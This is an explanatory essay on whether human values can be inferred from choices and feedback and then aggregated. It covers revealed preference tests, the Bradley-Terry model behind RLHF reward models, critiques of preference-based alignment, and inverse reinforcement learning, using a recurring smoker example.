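# Can human values be extracted from behavioural data and aggregated, and are they reducible to data?

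## Values, preferences and the data that are said to reveal them

Economists, pollsters, psychologists and, more recently, computer scientists have tried to work out what people value from records of what they do and say. This depends on the claims that what people do reveals what they care about, that an observer can record this as data, and that some procedure can combine the results for many people into one target for an institution or a machine to pursue. The usual way of training an AI assistant relies on nearly all of this, whereas a supermarket's sales forecast relies on only a small part.

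Suppose a woman says in every survey that health matters most to her, but she also buys cigarettes. By her own account, health is a *value* of hers, meaning something a person cares about or judges worth caring about. Her purchase shows a *preference*, an attitude that ranks one option above another, in this case the cigarettes above the money they cost. Her survey answers and the receipt are both *behavioural data*, a term that covers any record of what people do or say, including clicks, ratings and demonstrations of how to do a task. Economists call the preference they infer from the receipt a *revealed preference* because it is based on a choice rather than a statement.

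An analyst can put all this in a form that a computer can use. A *utility function* assigns numbers to options so that preferred options get higher numbers. An analyst who has only the receipt would give the cigarettes a higher number than the cash. A *reward function* assigns numbers to states and actions, and the analyst treats the woman as trying to get a high total over time. Tonight's relief adds to the total, and each breathless year later on subtracts from it. A *label* is a judgement that someone attaches to a case. If a researcher shows her a photograph of a man smoking beside a pram and she calls it "selfish", that word is a label, and it is behavioural data just as the receipt is.

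Suppose a woman tells a pollster that she values her health, but her receipts show that she buys cigarettes. Neither the answer nor the receipts can establish which better reflects her values. She may care less about health than she says, she may care as much as she says but be addicted, or she may value both her health and ten minutes of calm outside the office, and trade one off against the other. Social psychologists call the difference between what people profess and what they do the attitude-behaviour gap. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, attributes it to constraints in people's surroundings, trade-offs between values, and uncertainty, under which many people choose inconsistently. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, adds that revealed preferences can be irrational, malicious or based on false information, and that people who live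 with poverty or discrimination sometimes lower their hopes to avoid disappointment. Their choices may be a poor guide to what they would want with better prospects.

Researchers disagree about whether a value is anything more than a preference. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) defines values as "systematic preferences" and holds that most of them are implicit, so that people rely on them without being aware of it. By that definition, a woman's daily purchase of cigarettes is decent evidence of a value she would never name. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) places values and preferences at different levels of a hierarchy and criticises researchers for rarely addressing the difference explicitly. If that is right, twenty years of receipts could record her habit completely without showing what she would tell her children about smoking.

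### Three questions that often run together

Can anyone infer values from data? Are values anything over and above data? Can a procedure combine many people's values into one? The answers to these questions can differ, although it is easy to assume that a yes to one means a yes to all.

An observer might learn people's values from data even if values are not reducible to data. A doctor can learn from a thermometer that a patient has a fever, though the fever is not the reading. Similarly, the observer might learn from receipts, diaries and conversation that a woman values her health, even if the value itself is something beyond those records, such as a judgement she could give reasons for. Alternatively, her valuing health might just be the whole pattern of what she does, says and would do in every circumstance. A shop's records contain only a few hundred entries from that pattern, and a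 great many different patterns would fit them. Someone can therefore believe that values reduce to some ideal kind of data and still doubt that anyone will recover them from the data available.

How to combine people's values is a separate question. Even if we knew exactly what each of a hundred neighbours wanted, we would still have to decide whether to ban smoking in their shared courtyard, because they want different things and any rule for weighing their wishes reflects a view of what is fair. Yet the neighbours could vote on a ban without any theory of what values are. Gabriel divides the subject differently from these three questions, separating the technical problem of encoding values in a machine from the normative problem of which values it would be right to encode, and argues that technical work alone cannot settle the normative problem. On this account, the aim is to find principles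 that people with many different reasonable views could accept, which does not require finding the true moral theory first. Gabriel names three ways to look for such principles: an existing consensus, such as the one around human rights; a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy; and social choice, which includes both voting and the mathematical merging of many rankings into one.

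### How comparisons become a reward model

Philosophers and economists had long asked these questions before engineers needed a working answer for reinforcement learning. In this method, a system tries actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. Somebody has to define the score, but nobody knows how to write a scoring rule for most of what people want from a machine.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a video-game player and asked which clip they liked better. Each choice took three to five seconds on average. A program fitted a reward function to the choices while the robot learned to maximise that reward. With about an hour of such feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a movement for which there was no obvious formula for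 the reward.

The method relies on an assumption that Christiano and colleagues state explicitly. They evaluate the system as if a reward function had "generated" the human's preferences, so that the person prefers whichever clip has the higher total reward. They allow for error by assuming that people answer at random one time in ten. Contractors could mark two clips as equally good, and the program used that answer. If they said they could not compare the two, the pair was left out of the database. This hardly matters for robot gymnastics, but when the choice is between values such as honesty and kindness, the inability to compare might be the most informative answer a person gives.

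Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, brought the same idea to language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers to users' requests, and the researchers trained an existing language model, GPT-3, to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to each of some 33,000 requests. The researchers used these rankings to train a *reward model*, a second network that gives each answer a single score. They fitted it so that the wider the gap between two scores, the more likely a person is to prefer the higher-scoring answer. Lastly, they trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting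 point. The contractors preferred the result to the original GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a public dataset. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and suggested checking a recent source. The user preferred the longer answer. Training uses that comparison to slightly adjust the scores of the two answers, but the comparison alone does not show whether the user liked the accuracy, the caution or the complete sentences. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* raises the same problem for more serious cases, arguing that RLHF treats all feedback alike, whether it comes from a deep moral commitment or a passing taste.

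When Ouyang's team trained reward models on some of the contractors and tested them on the rest, the models predicted the unseen contractors' choices about 70 per cent of the time. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time, so the models did nearly as well as another contractor would have. This is a real success at inferring preferences from data, but the preferences are those of these contractors under these instructions. The instructions decided which value the rankings expressed. During training the researchers told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first, and for the final evaluation they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

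Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this in a passage headed "Who are we aligning to?", which lists the contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia; the researchers themselves, who wrote the instructions and ruled on hard cases; and OpenAI's customers, who supplied the requests. They deny that any of these groups is the right source of preferences, and they distinguish the contractors' and researchers' preferences from broader "human values". Each comparison was usually judged by only one contractor, to limit costs.

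Newer methods change parts of the procedure. Liu and colleagues describe direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. This method still depends on preference data. They also describe methods that take the feedback from another AI system or from an automatic check of the answer. An automatic check avoids the problem where a right answer exists, as in arithmetic, but is little help in the case of the woman and her cigarettes.

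Developers now have to decide cases close to hers. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, argues that the company's models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. But the specification itself, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, also warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" puts its own judgement in place of the person's. Its example is a user about to send an angry email. The model may suggest that the user will regret it, and may appeal to the user's "deeper commitments", but it must not treat its prediction that the user will change their mind as a decision the user has already made. Under the same rule, an assistant that orders the woman's weekly groceries could buy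 the cigarettes or mention her health, but it could not quietly leave them off the list.

### The preferentist approach

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls the outlook behind these methods *preferentist*. AI alignment is the project of making AI systems act reliably in accordance with the values of one or more people. The paper argues that most alignment work is preferentist, meaning that it accepts two or more of the following theses.

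- Human behaviour comes close to maximising the satisfaction of preferences, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
- To be rational is to maximise expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
- An AI system aligned with one person acts so as to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
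- An AI system aligned with several people does the same for their preferences in aggregate.

They call this a cluster of views rather than a single theory, and a person can hold some without the rest. An economist might accept the first thesis as a useful approximation for predicting cigarette sales but reject the third because a good assistant does not feed an addiction. None of the four theses entails that a value is nothing more than a preference. Preferentists need only the weaker claim, which is easier to defend, that preferences represent values well enough to guide decisions.

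Even Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the assumption that people maximise the satisfaction of their preferences "wildly successful" as a theory. It underlies modern economics and has shaped sociology, law and cognitive science. Preferences are also comparatively easy to collect, because most people can pick the more considerate of two answers, though few can write down what makes an answer considerate.

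They object that a preference ranking leaves out the meaning of the concepts people use when they deliberate, such as "cruel" or "loyal", and that a single scale presumes a person's values trade off against one another at some rate. They add that expected utility theory offers no guidance on which preferences are acceptable. They would rather align each system with norms that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. Li gives an example from hospitals, where nurses may put more weight on caring for the whole patient and speaking up for the patient, and physicians on accurate diagnosis. A system trained on the two groups' pooled preferences might blur a difference that matters to both. Li concludes only that developers should not rely on preferences without discussing what they are supposed to represent.

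### An audit of 94 alignment papers

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether preferentism is as common as its critics suppose. They started from four much-cited papers, including those by Christiano's and Ouyang's teams, and gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by citation count, excluded papers that mention value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two of five co-authors read each paper and answered thirteen questions about it, most of which offered two answers and a third option for unclear cases. They discussed many of their disagreements, but not all. The questions drew on philosophy, sociology and anthropology, where a value is often a shared conception of what is good or proper rather than a ranking.

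| Finding | Share of the 94 papers |
|---|---|
| Neither define nor describe what they mean by values | 79% |
| Treat values as measurable | 90% |
| Let preferences stand in for values | 82% |
| Use utility maximisation, openly or implicitly | 87% |
| Name no particular group whose values they mean | 91% |

By contrast, 9 per cent of the papers took principles as the basis of values. These figures are lopsided, but some are more reliable than others. Smart and colleagues report that their annotators agreed about 85 per cent of the time overall, but their rates for individual questions average nearer 70. The 79 per cent figure comes from the question of whether a paper defines value at all. Annotators gave the same answer to that question in 75 per cent of cases, but Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was only 0.22. Kappa tends to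 be low when nearly all the papers get the same answer, so this result is less serious than it looks. For the other four findings in the table, raw agreement ran from 80 to 89 per cent. Agreement was lower on questions that called for more interpretation. The annotators agreed barely half the time on whether a paper treats values as fixed or changing, and on whether its description of values is "thin" (bare evaluation) or "thick" (evaluation set in a social context). The audit's figures on those two points (53 per cent static, 66 per cent thin) therefore deserve little weight.

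The sampling matters more, because all four starting papers are about training models on human preferences or feedback, and papers that cite them will tend to use the same tools. Smart's team concede that the 87 per cent is unsurprising, since utility maximisation is built into RLHF. The count is good evidence about research that grew out of RLHF, but weaker evidence about alignment research as a whole.

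An engineer can also optimise for preferences while knowing that they are a proxy. Smart's team therefore seem to go too far when they argue that anyone who adopts preference optimisation is committed to believing, at a minimum, that values are individual, static and reducible to a single scale. Ouyang's team optimised for preferences and expressly declined to call them human values. In another paper in the sample, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI openly set aside the philosophical questions about human values, on the assumption that researchers can avoid the worst outcomes without answering them. The audit does establish, however, that authors in this literature seldom explain what their proxy is a proxy for.

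The sample stops in 2024, so it misses most of the recent work on plural and "thick" accounts of values, some of which responds to the same complaints. It also cannot show whether authors have since become more explicit.

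## From observed choices to a utility function

When alignment researchers use preferences as a proxy for values, they rely on an older idea from economics, that people's preferences can be inferred from their choices. Paul Samuelson proposed it in 1938. Economists then explained purchases by the utility that goods gave their buyers, but nobody knew how to measure utility, and Samuelson wanted a theory of demand that mentioned only observable choices. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) observes that over the next thirty years this attempt to remove utility from economics produced the tools for deriving it. Samuelson used a consistency condition on choices to derive some of the predictions that economists had drawn from utility. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker found a stronger condition that gave the rest, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function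 from a finite list of purchases.

An economist can use those tools without taking any view of what a preference is, because the arithmetic is the same either way. Some economists and philosophers hold that a preference is nothing more than a pattern in someone's choices. Beck, who argues against this view, finds that it still has considerable support among economists, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most economists never followed Samuelson in holding it.

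### Testing purchases for consistency

The input is a list of shopping trips, with the prices and the quantities the shopper bought on each. If she buys one basket when another would have cost no more, the economist infers that she likes the first at least as much as the second. If the other basket would have cost less, the economist infers that she likes the first more, because she could have bought the cheaper basket and spent the change on a little more of everything.

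That last step assumes that more is better, and the theory needs some assumption of this kind. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out that a person who was indifferent between all baskets might buy anything. A utility function that gives every basket the same number therefore fits every possible record.

A shopper's record fails the test if it contains a cycle, meaning a chain of baskets in which the shopper's choices show each to be at least as good as the next, and the last to be strictly better than the first. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that there be no such cycles.

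Suppose a shopper buys only apples and loaves. On Monday an apple costs 1 and a loaf costs 2, and she buys one apple and two loaves, written (1, 2). On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys two apples and one loaf, written (2, 1).

| | Cost of (1, 2) | Cost of (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, at prices (1, 2) | 5 (bought) | 4 |
| Tuesday, at prices (2, 1) | 4 | 5 (bought) |

On Monday the shopper spent 5 on (1, 2) when she could have bought (2, 1) for 4. If more is always better, a utility function that fits this choice must give (1, 2) the higher number. On Tuesday she spent 5 on (2, 1) when she could have bought (1, 2) for 4, so the same function must also give (2, 1) the higher number, which is impossible. Her choices are odd because she buys more of whichever good is more expensive.

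Now suppose that she buys more of whichever good is cheaper, taking (2, 1) on Monday and (1, 2) on Tuesday. She spends 4 each day, and the other basket would have cost 5, so neither choice reveals which basket she prefers. There is therefore no circle, and her choices satisfy GARP. Afriat proved that for any finite record that satisfies GARP, there is a utility function that rises with every good and gives each basket she bought at least as high a number as anything else she could have afforded that day.

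The proof also provides a recipe. For each trip *t*, find a number *u* for the basket she bought and a positive number *λ* for what an extra unit of money was worth to her that day. For every pair of trips *s* and *t*, these must satisfy

*u*(s) ≤ *u*(t) + *λ*(t) × (cost of basket *s* at the prices of trip *t* − amount spent on trip *t*).

A computer can find such numbers quickly whenever they exist. The utility of any basket is then the lowest value the right-hand side takes across the trips when that basket replaces *s*. For the consistent shopper, setting both *u*s to 0 and both *λ*s to 1 works. Her utility from *a* apples and *b* loaves is then the smaller of *a* + 2*b* and 2*a* + *b*, minus 4. The two baskets she bought score 0, and nothing else she could afford on either day scores higher.

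But this is only one of many functions that fit her two trips. Multiplying the number of apples by the number of loaves fits equally well. The two functions rank some baskets differently, but only ones she has never had to choose between. For example, the first ranks four apples and no bread above one apple and one loaf, while the second ranks them the other way. More trips would rule out some functions, but many generally still fit a finite record.

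Choices can also pass the test without being sensible. Dziewulski and colleagues give the example of a person who buys a ticket that pays 1 if a fair coin lands heads, when the same money would have bought two tickets that each pay 1 if it lands tails. The two tickets would have given the same chance of a prize twice as large. The record still passes because it contains only one purchase, and an inconsistency requires at least two.

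### How far a record falls short

Real purchase records often fail the test, and a pass-or-fail result does not distinguish a small mistake from widespread inconsistency. Afriat's efficiency index measures the size of the failure. The economist compares the shopper's basket only with baskets that cost at most a fraction *e* of what she spent, rather than with everything she could have afforded. Lowering *e* first removes the baskets that cost nearly as much as she spent. The index is the highest *e* at which her choices no longer form circles.

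The inconsistent shopper spent 5 each day, and the basket she passed up cost 4. At *e* = 0.9, the economist treats only baskets costing up to 4.50 as affordable. The other basket still costs less than that limit on both days, so the contradiction remains. At *e* = 0.8, the limit is exactly 4, and her choices imply only that each day she liked what she bought at least as much as the other basket. This can hold on both days if she is indifferent between the two baskets, so her index is 0.8.

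This means that some utility function ranks each of her purchases at least as high as anything she could have bought for up to 80 per cent of what she spent. She behaves like someone with consistent preferences who may waste up to a fifth of her budget. The figure does not mean that 80 per cent of her choices were rational, and it does not measure whether she wanted the right things.

The index can be a perfect 1 even when someone fails the test, as *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes. If both goods had cost 1 on Monday, the two baskets would have cost the same that day, and her Monday and Tuesday purchases would still have contradicted each other. But any *e* below 1, however close, removes Monday's comparison and therefore the contradiction, so her index would be 1.

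### From repeated comparisons to scores

Afriat's numbers represent only the order of a person's preferences. The philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman, in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, compares such a utility function to a list on lined paper, with preferred options on higher lines. Any numbering works as long as higher lines get higher numbers. A reward model needs more than an order, because its training depends on the size of the gap between two scores. It also has to handle people who choose A today and B tomorrow.

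The usual solution is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *r*A and *r*B are the scores of two options, the probability that a person picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*A − *r*B))).

With equal scores, the exponential is 1 and the probability is one half. If people pick A three times in four, 1 + exp(−(*r*A − *r*B)) must equal 4/3, so the exponential is 1/3 and the gap between the scores is ln 3, or about 1.1. Engineers fit the scores to thousands of comparisons at once, finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, identifies the formula as the binary logit, which economists use to model choices between two options.

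The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes none of them, so a reward model can show whether one answer is better than another but not whether either is good. The formula also implies that if people prefer A to B 75 per cent of the time and B to C 75 per cent of the time, they should prefer A to C exactly 90 per cent of the time, because the two gaps add up to 2 ln 3. Afriat's test requires nothing so precise, so Rawat describes the Bradley-Terry assumption as strictly stronger than GARP.

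The gap measures how reliably people choose one option over the other, not how strongly they feel about the choice. Almost everyone would take £100 over £99 every time, which implies an enormous gap between two options that differ by a pound. A person torn between two careers might choose either on a given day, which implies a gap near zero even though a great deal is at stake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a more general version of the formula, known as Boltzmann rationality, in which a separate number, β, sets how closely choices follow utility. At β = 0 people choose at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably they choose the best option. Observing that someone chooses one option 75 per cent of the time therefore fixes only β times the gap, at about 1.1. The gap itself could be 1.1 if β is 1, or 2.2 if β is 0.5.

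More data does not help if the form of the utility function is wrong. Rawat simulated a worker who cares about wages and about amenities such as an easy commute, and tested several fitting methods using only the worker's preferences between pairs of careers. A method that assumed the right form of utility needed only 25 comparisons to find a strategy for taking and leaving jobs that was worth 99.9 per cent of the best possible. A flexible neural network matched that by 5,000 comparisons. A method that treated all jobs as having the same amenities stayed at 91 per cent however many comparisons Rawat added.

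The formula treats departures from the best choice as random, but people also err systematically, which is a harder problem. Even if someone made no errors, their choices could be misleading evidence of what they value.

### Choices made on false beliefs

Hausman argues that choices come from preferences and beliefs together, and that nobody can infer either from choices without assuming something about the other. His example is Shakespeare's Romeo, who takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead, when she has only swallowed a potion that imitates death. Romeo could have eloped with her, so if choices define preferences, he preferred dying to eloping with Juliet. Hausman had already concluded in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000) that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference.

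The same difficulty arises in practical work. Hausman cites a study that estimated what Kenyan parents would pay to protect their children from diarrhoea, based on what households would pay to protect their water sources. The estimate depends on what the parents believe about the causes of diarrhoea. A parent who doubts that the water is to blame will pay little, and a careless analyst will take this as a lack of concern for the child. A contractor who rates answers for an AI company can mislead in the same way by preferring a false answer they believe is true.

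One reply is to recover beliefs and preferences together by offering people bets. A woman's utility can be set at 0 for an apple and 1 for a loaf. If she is indifferent between a pineapple and a bet that gives her a 60 per cent chance of the loaf and otherwise the apple, her utility for the pineapple is 0.6. She is then offered a second bet, which gives her the loaf if it rains tomorrow and the apple if it does not. If she is indifferent between that bet and the pineapple, she must think the chance of rain is 60 per cent. Hausman accepts that this works in principle, provided that her preferences are stable and satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and given a further assumption to start from (here, that she believes the stated odds of the first bet).

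The philosopher Johanna Thoma offers a different defence. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado, Thoma would have the economist describe the options as Sam saw them. The economist would then record that Sam chose "what looks like avocado", not that Sam likes spoonfuls of wasabi. The description should include any feature that would change Sam's choice if Sam believed it was present. Beck answers that those are exactly the features Sam cares about. Anyone who follows Thoma's rule must already know something about Sam's preferences to describe what Sam chose.

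Beck's answer seems right, and it counts against defining preferences as choices but not against inferring them from choices. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, treat preferences as real mental states that economists postulate to explain behaviour, much as physicists postulate electrons. Guala takes a middle position, that preferences are dispositions to choose that depend on what a person believes. On both accounts, behaviour is still evidence of preferences. Hausman himself says that no one doubts that economists infer preferences from behaviour, including what people say, together with assumptions about beliefs. Often the easiest way to check those assumptions is to ask people, which brings back the statements that Samuelson had tried to do without.

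### Choices made from commitment

Bonnie would enjoy a night out with her friends, but she stays at home because she has promised to babysit. In 1977 the economist Amartya Sen argued that economic theory had no proper place for choices like this. He called them *commitment*, in which a person acts on a promise or a principle even though another option would leave her better off. Hausman (2012), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, attributes to Sen two main readings of a preference ranking, either as a ranking by expected benefit to oneself or as a representation of choices. A ranking by expected benefit would wrongly predict that Bonnie goes out, while a ranking that represents her choices would not show which evening would have been better for her.

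Hausman replies that a preference in economics is a "total" comparison, which takes in every consideration the person thinks relevant. In ordinary speech Bonnie's promise competes with her preference, but on Hausman's view her preference takes the promise into account, so she prefers to stay at home. Sen's case is then no longer a counterexample, and an economist can predict what she will do that evening.

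The reply works for prediction, but it gives up the link between preference and benefit. Suppose an AI assistant plans Bonnie's weekends and has only the record of where she spent the last ten. If it treats the record as a guide to what she enjoys, it will fill her diary with babysitting, because the record doesn't show that she was keeping a promise. More varied observations would help. If a neighbour releases Bonnie from the promise one Saturday and she leaves within five minutes, that choice distinguishes duty from enjoyment. But someone has to suspect that there are two motives before looking for such a Saturday, and the people who run a shop or an app usually have no reason to suspect it.

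### Options that may have no ranking

Every method so far assumes that a person who compares two options finds one better or finds them equally good. The philosopher Ruth Chang disputes this with the small-improvement argument. Suppose a woman can train as a nurse or as a sculptor. She knows both lives well, thinks hard, and judges neither to be better. If they were equally good, any improvement to one would make it the better choice. But when the hospital offers another £500 a year, she still judges neither to be better, so the two careers were not equally good. Chang calls such options "on a par".

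No utility function can represent her judgements. If she judges neither career better, the function must give both the same number. It must also give nursing with the raise a higher number than nursing without it, and therefore a higher number than sculpture. But she denies that nursing with the raise is better than sculpture.

A record of choices will not show the problem, because she eventually enrols somewhere. Hausman notes that if choice reveals preference, incomplete preferences are impossible, since people always do something, even if it is refusing to choose. Christiano's team removed this kind of evidence from their data when they dropped the pairs of clips that contractors could not compare. Comparisons from many people could still reveal the problem. Suppose people split evenly between the two careers, split evenly again after the raise, but prefer nursing with the raise to nursing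 without it nine times in ten. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the even splits make all three scores equal, but the nine-in-ten preference requires a gap of about 2.2 between nursing with the raise and nursing without it.

Some philosophers reply that the woman is merely uncertain, and that one career may be better even though she cannot tell which. Similarly, someone who cannot tell which of two heavy suitcases weighs more will still be unable to tell after adding a paperback to one of them, yet one does weigh more. Chang answers that in some cases there is nothing left to find out, as when a person has tasted two drinks and asks which tastes better to her. The dispute is unresolved, and choice data will not resolve it, because a person who cannot tell which option is better may behave identically to a person for whom there is no answer.

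Hausman doesn't think it is irrational to fail to rank some options, and he suggests treating completeness as a limit on where the theory applies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead point to representations that allow for gaps, such as utilities with several components. For example, nursing might score 7 for security and 3 for creativity, and sculpture 3 and 8. One option counts as better only if it is at least as high on both scales and higher on one. A raise that lifts nursing's security to 7.2 then makes nursing better than it was, but still neither better nor worse than sculpture, as the woman said. Two scales therefore represent her judgements more faithfully than one. But they don't determine a choice when each option is higher on a different scale, and if a system has to maximise a single score, someone must set a rate of exchange between security and creativity.

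### Choices against written instructions

Since choices are such imperfect evidence, it might be better to ask people what they want. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two approaches using adults recruited online in the United States. Each person chose between two lotteries 13 times, then wrote a prompt in their own words telling an AI agent how to choose lotteries for them. They could look back at their choices as they wrote. They then made 13 new choices of a similar kind. Participants had a reason to take care, since their bonus could depend on what either agent chose. Ellis and Huang excluded people who had pasted text into their prompts or written nothing informative, which left 267. They gave one copy of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 a person's first 13 choices and another copy the same person's prompt, and had each predict the new choices.

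| What the predictor had to go on | Later choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Choices on two easy questions | 68% |
| The person's written prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| All 13 choices, using a standard economic model of risk | 75% |

Predictions based on a person's choices were three percentage points more accurate than those based on a prompt in their own words, a small but statistically clear difference. Two choices were enough to match the prompt if they came from the harder questions or from questions designed to expose departures from expected utility theory. Two choices on easy questions, where nearly everyone agrees, were not enough. Most of the accuracy came from knowing how people in general choose, which gave a baseline of 65 per cent. A person's own words added six points to this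 and their choices added nine.

The problem seems to be how people wrote their prompts, since prompts that Claude wrote from the same choices did about as well as the choices themselves. People wrote about the "highest" prize and the "chance" of winning, while Claude wrote far more often about "expected value". The gap between choices and people's prompts was widest for those whose choices broke the rules of expected utility theory. Such a person might prefer a certain prize to an 80 per cent chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of the larger prize to a 25 per cent chance of the smaller one. For people who never showed such patterns, choices and prompts did not differ significantly. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who do show them have more complicated preferences, which they can act on more easily than they can describe.

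The averages conceal large differences between people. Choices worked better for 46 per cent of participants and prompts for 28 per cent, with the rest tied. Participants were also poor at telling which group they were in. Among those for whom one agent was better, 56 per cent picked that agent to act for them, which is not distinguishable from chance. Letting people choose how a machine learns their preferences may therefore do little to improve the result, though there may be other reasons to allow it.

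The experiment is encouraging evidence for Samuelson's idea. A handful of choices revealed information about individuals that they could not easily put into words, and this information helped predict choices they had not yet made. But lotteries suit the method unusually well. The screen displayed the odds, so false beliefs were unlikely to affect the choices. No participant was choosing the riskier bet to keep a promise. Every prize was an amount of money, which made the prizes easy to rank. The objections of Hausman, Sen and Chang have least force under these conditions, yet the best predictor still got a quarter of the choices wrong. Some of those errors may reflect people who would have chosen differently if asked again.

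The scoring also assumes that a person's later choices show what they truly want. This is reasonable for small gambles, but Ellis and Huang acknowledge that it becomes doubtful when stated and revealed preferences differ, such as when people give in to immediate temptation, because the person's true preferences may then be unclear. A program that predicted a smoker's purchases from her receipts would score higher than one that relied on what she said about her health, regardless of which was closer to what she values.

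## Telling what people want from the mistakes they make

To help a smoker, and not just predict what she buys, a program needs a way to tell which of her actions are mistakes. Suppose she smokes on every break at work and tells her sister that she wants to quit. Two assistants may predict equally well whether she will smoke on her next break, but one that treats smoking as her aim will order more cigarettes, while one that treats it as a mistake will suggest nicotine gum.

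### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Researchers who want a machine to learn someone's aims by watching them often use *inverse reinforcement learning*. The program starts with the person's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, which is the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they meant it for modelling how people and animals learn, and for giving machines a reward function for tasks the machines should do well. A reward function is often a much shorter description of what the person is doing than a direct copy of their behaviour, and it can guide the machine in situations the person never faced. Engineers have inferred rewards from expert drivers and used them to guide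 self-driving vehicles in new surroundings.

The observer needs a list of the states a person can be in, the actions open to them, and the chance that each action leads to each new state. The observer also needs a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The person's *policy* is what they do in every state. The observer looks for a reward function under which that policy yields the most total reward, or nearly the most.

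A person's behaviour always fits too many reward functions to single one out. A function that gives every action zero reward fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good. Ng and Russell excluded this function by adding requirements, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. For example, the observer can prefer reward functions under which the person's policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin.

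Other ambiguities are harder to remove. Suppose the smoker gains 5 points whenever she steps outside and loses 5 whenever she comes back in. If she always comes back, and delay does not matter to her, the two cancel and her behaviour gives no sign of either. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general result that an expert's behaviour identifies the reward only up to a term of this kind, which depends on the states the expert passes through. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the problem remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

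Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that under the standard assumptions about how people choose, this ambiguity does no harm as long as the machine acts in the environment where it learned, but that this is not guaranteed in a new environment. Suppose it rains on half of the smoker's breaks, and she cannot tell in advance. A reward of 10 for a dry cigarette and 0 for a wet one has the same average as a reward of 5 for either, so she would behave identically under both. If she moves somewhere sunnier, the average rises under the first reward function and stays at 5 under the second. An observer who watches her in both places can therefore tell the two functions apart. Watching people in more environments is the usual remedy for such ambiguities.

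### Planners and rewards

The remedy works only if the person is good at getting what they want, or fails in ways the observer already understands. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn without that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function, *R*, and a *planner*, *p*, which contains all of the person's reasoning, errors and biases. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, described by the policy *π* = *p*(*R*).

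To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they assume the observer already knows the whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. This includes what the smoker tells her sister, since talking is something people do. The only task left is to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces the policy whatever reward function it is given. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. Here are four ways to explain why someone smokes on every break.

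| | Reward for smoking | Reward for not smoking | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational smoker who likes smoking | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the higher reward |
| Weak-willed smoker who would rather not | 0 | 1 | Adds 2 to smoking when a craving comes, then takes the higher total |
| Perfectly perverse smoker | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lower reward |
| Smoker with no wants | 0 | 0 | Smokes, whatever the rewards are |

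All four also tell their sister that they want to quit. The rational smoker might say it to please her sister, and the weak-willed smoker means it. The perverse smoker says it because it gets her less of what she wants than keeping quiet would, and the smoker with no wants says it as automatically as she smokes.

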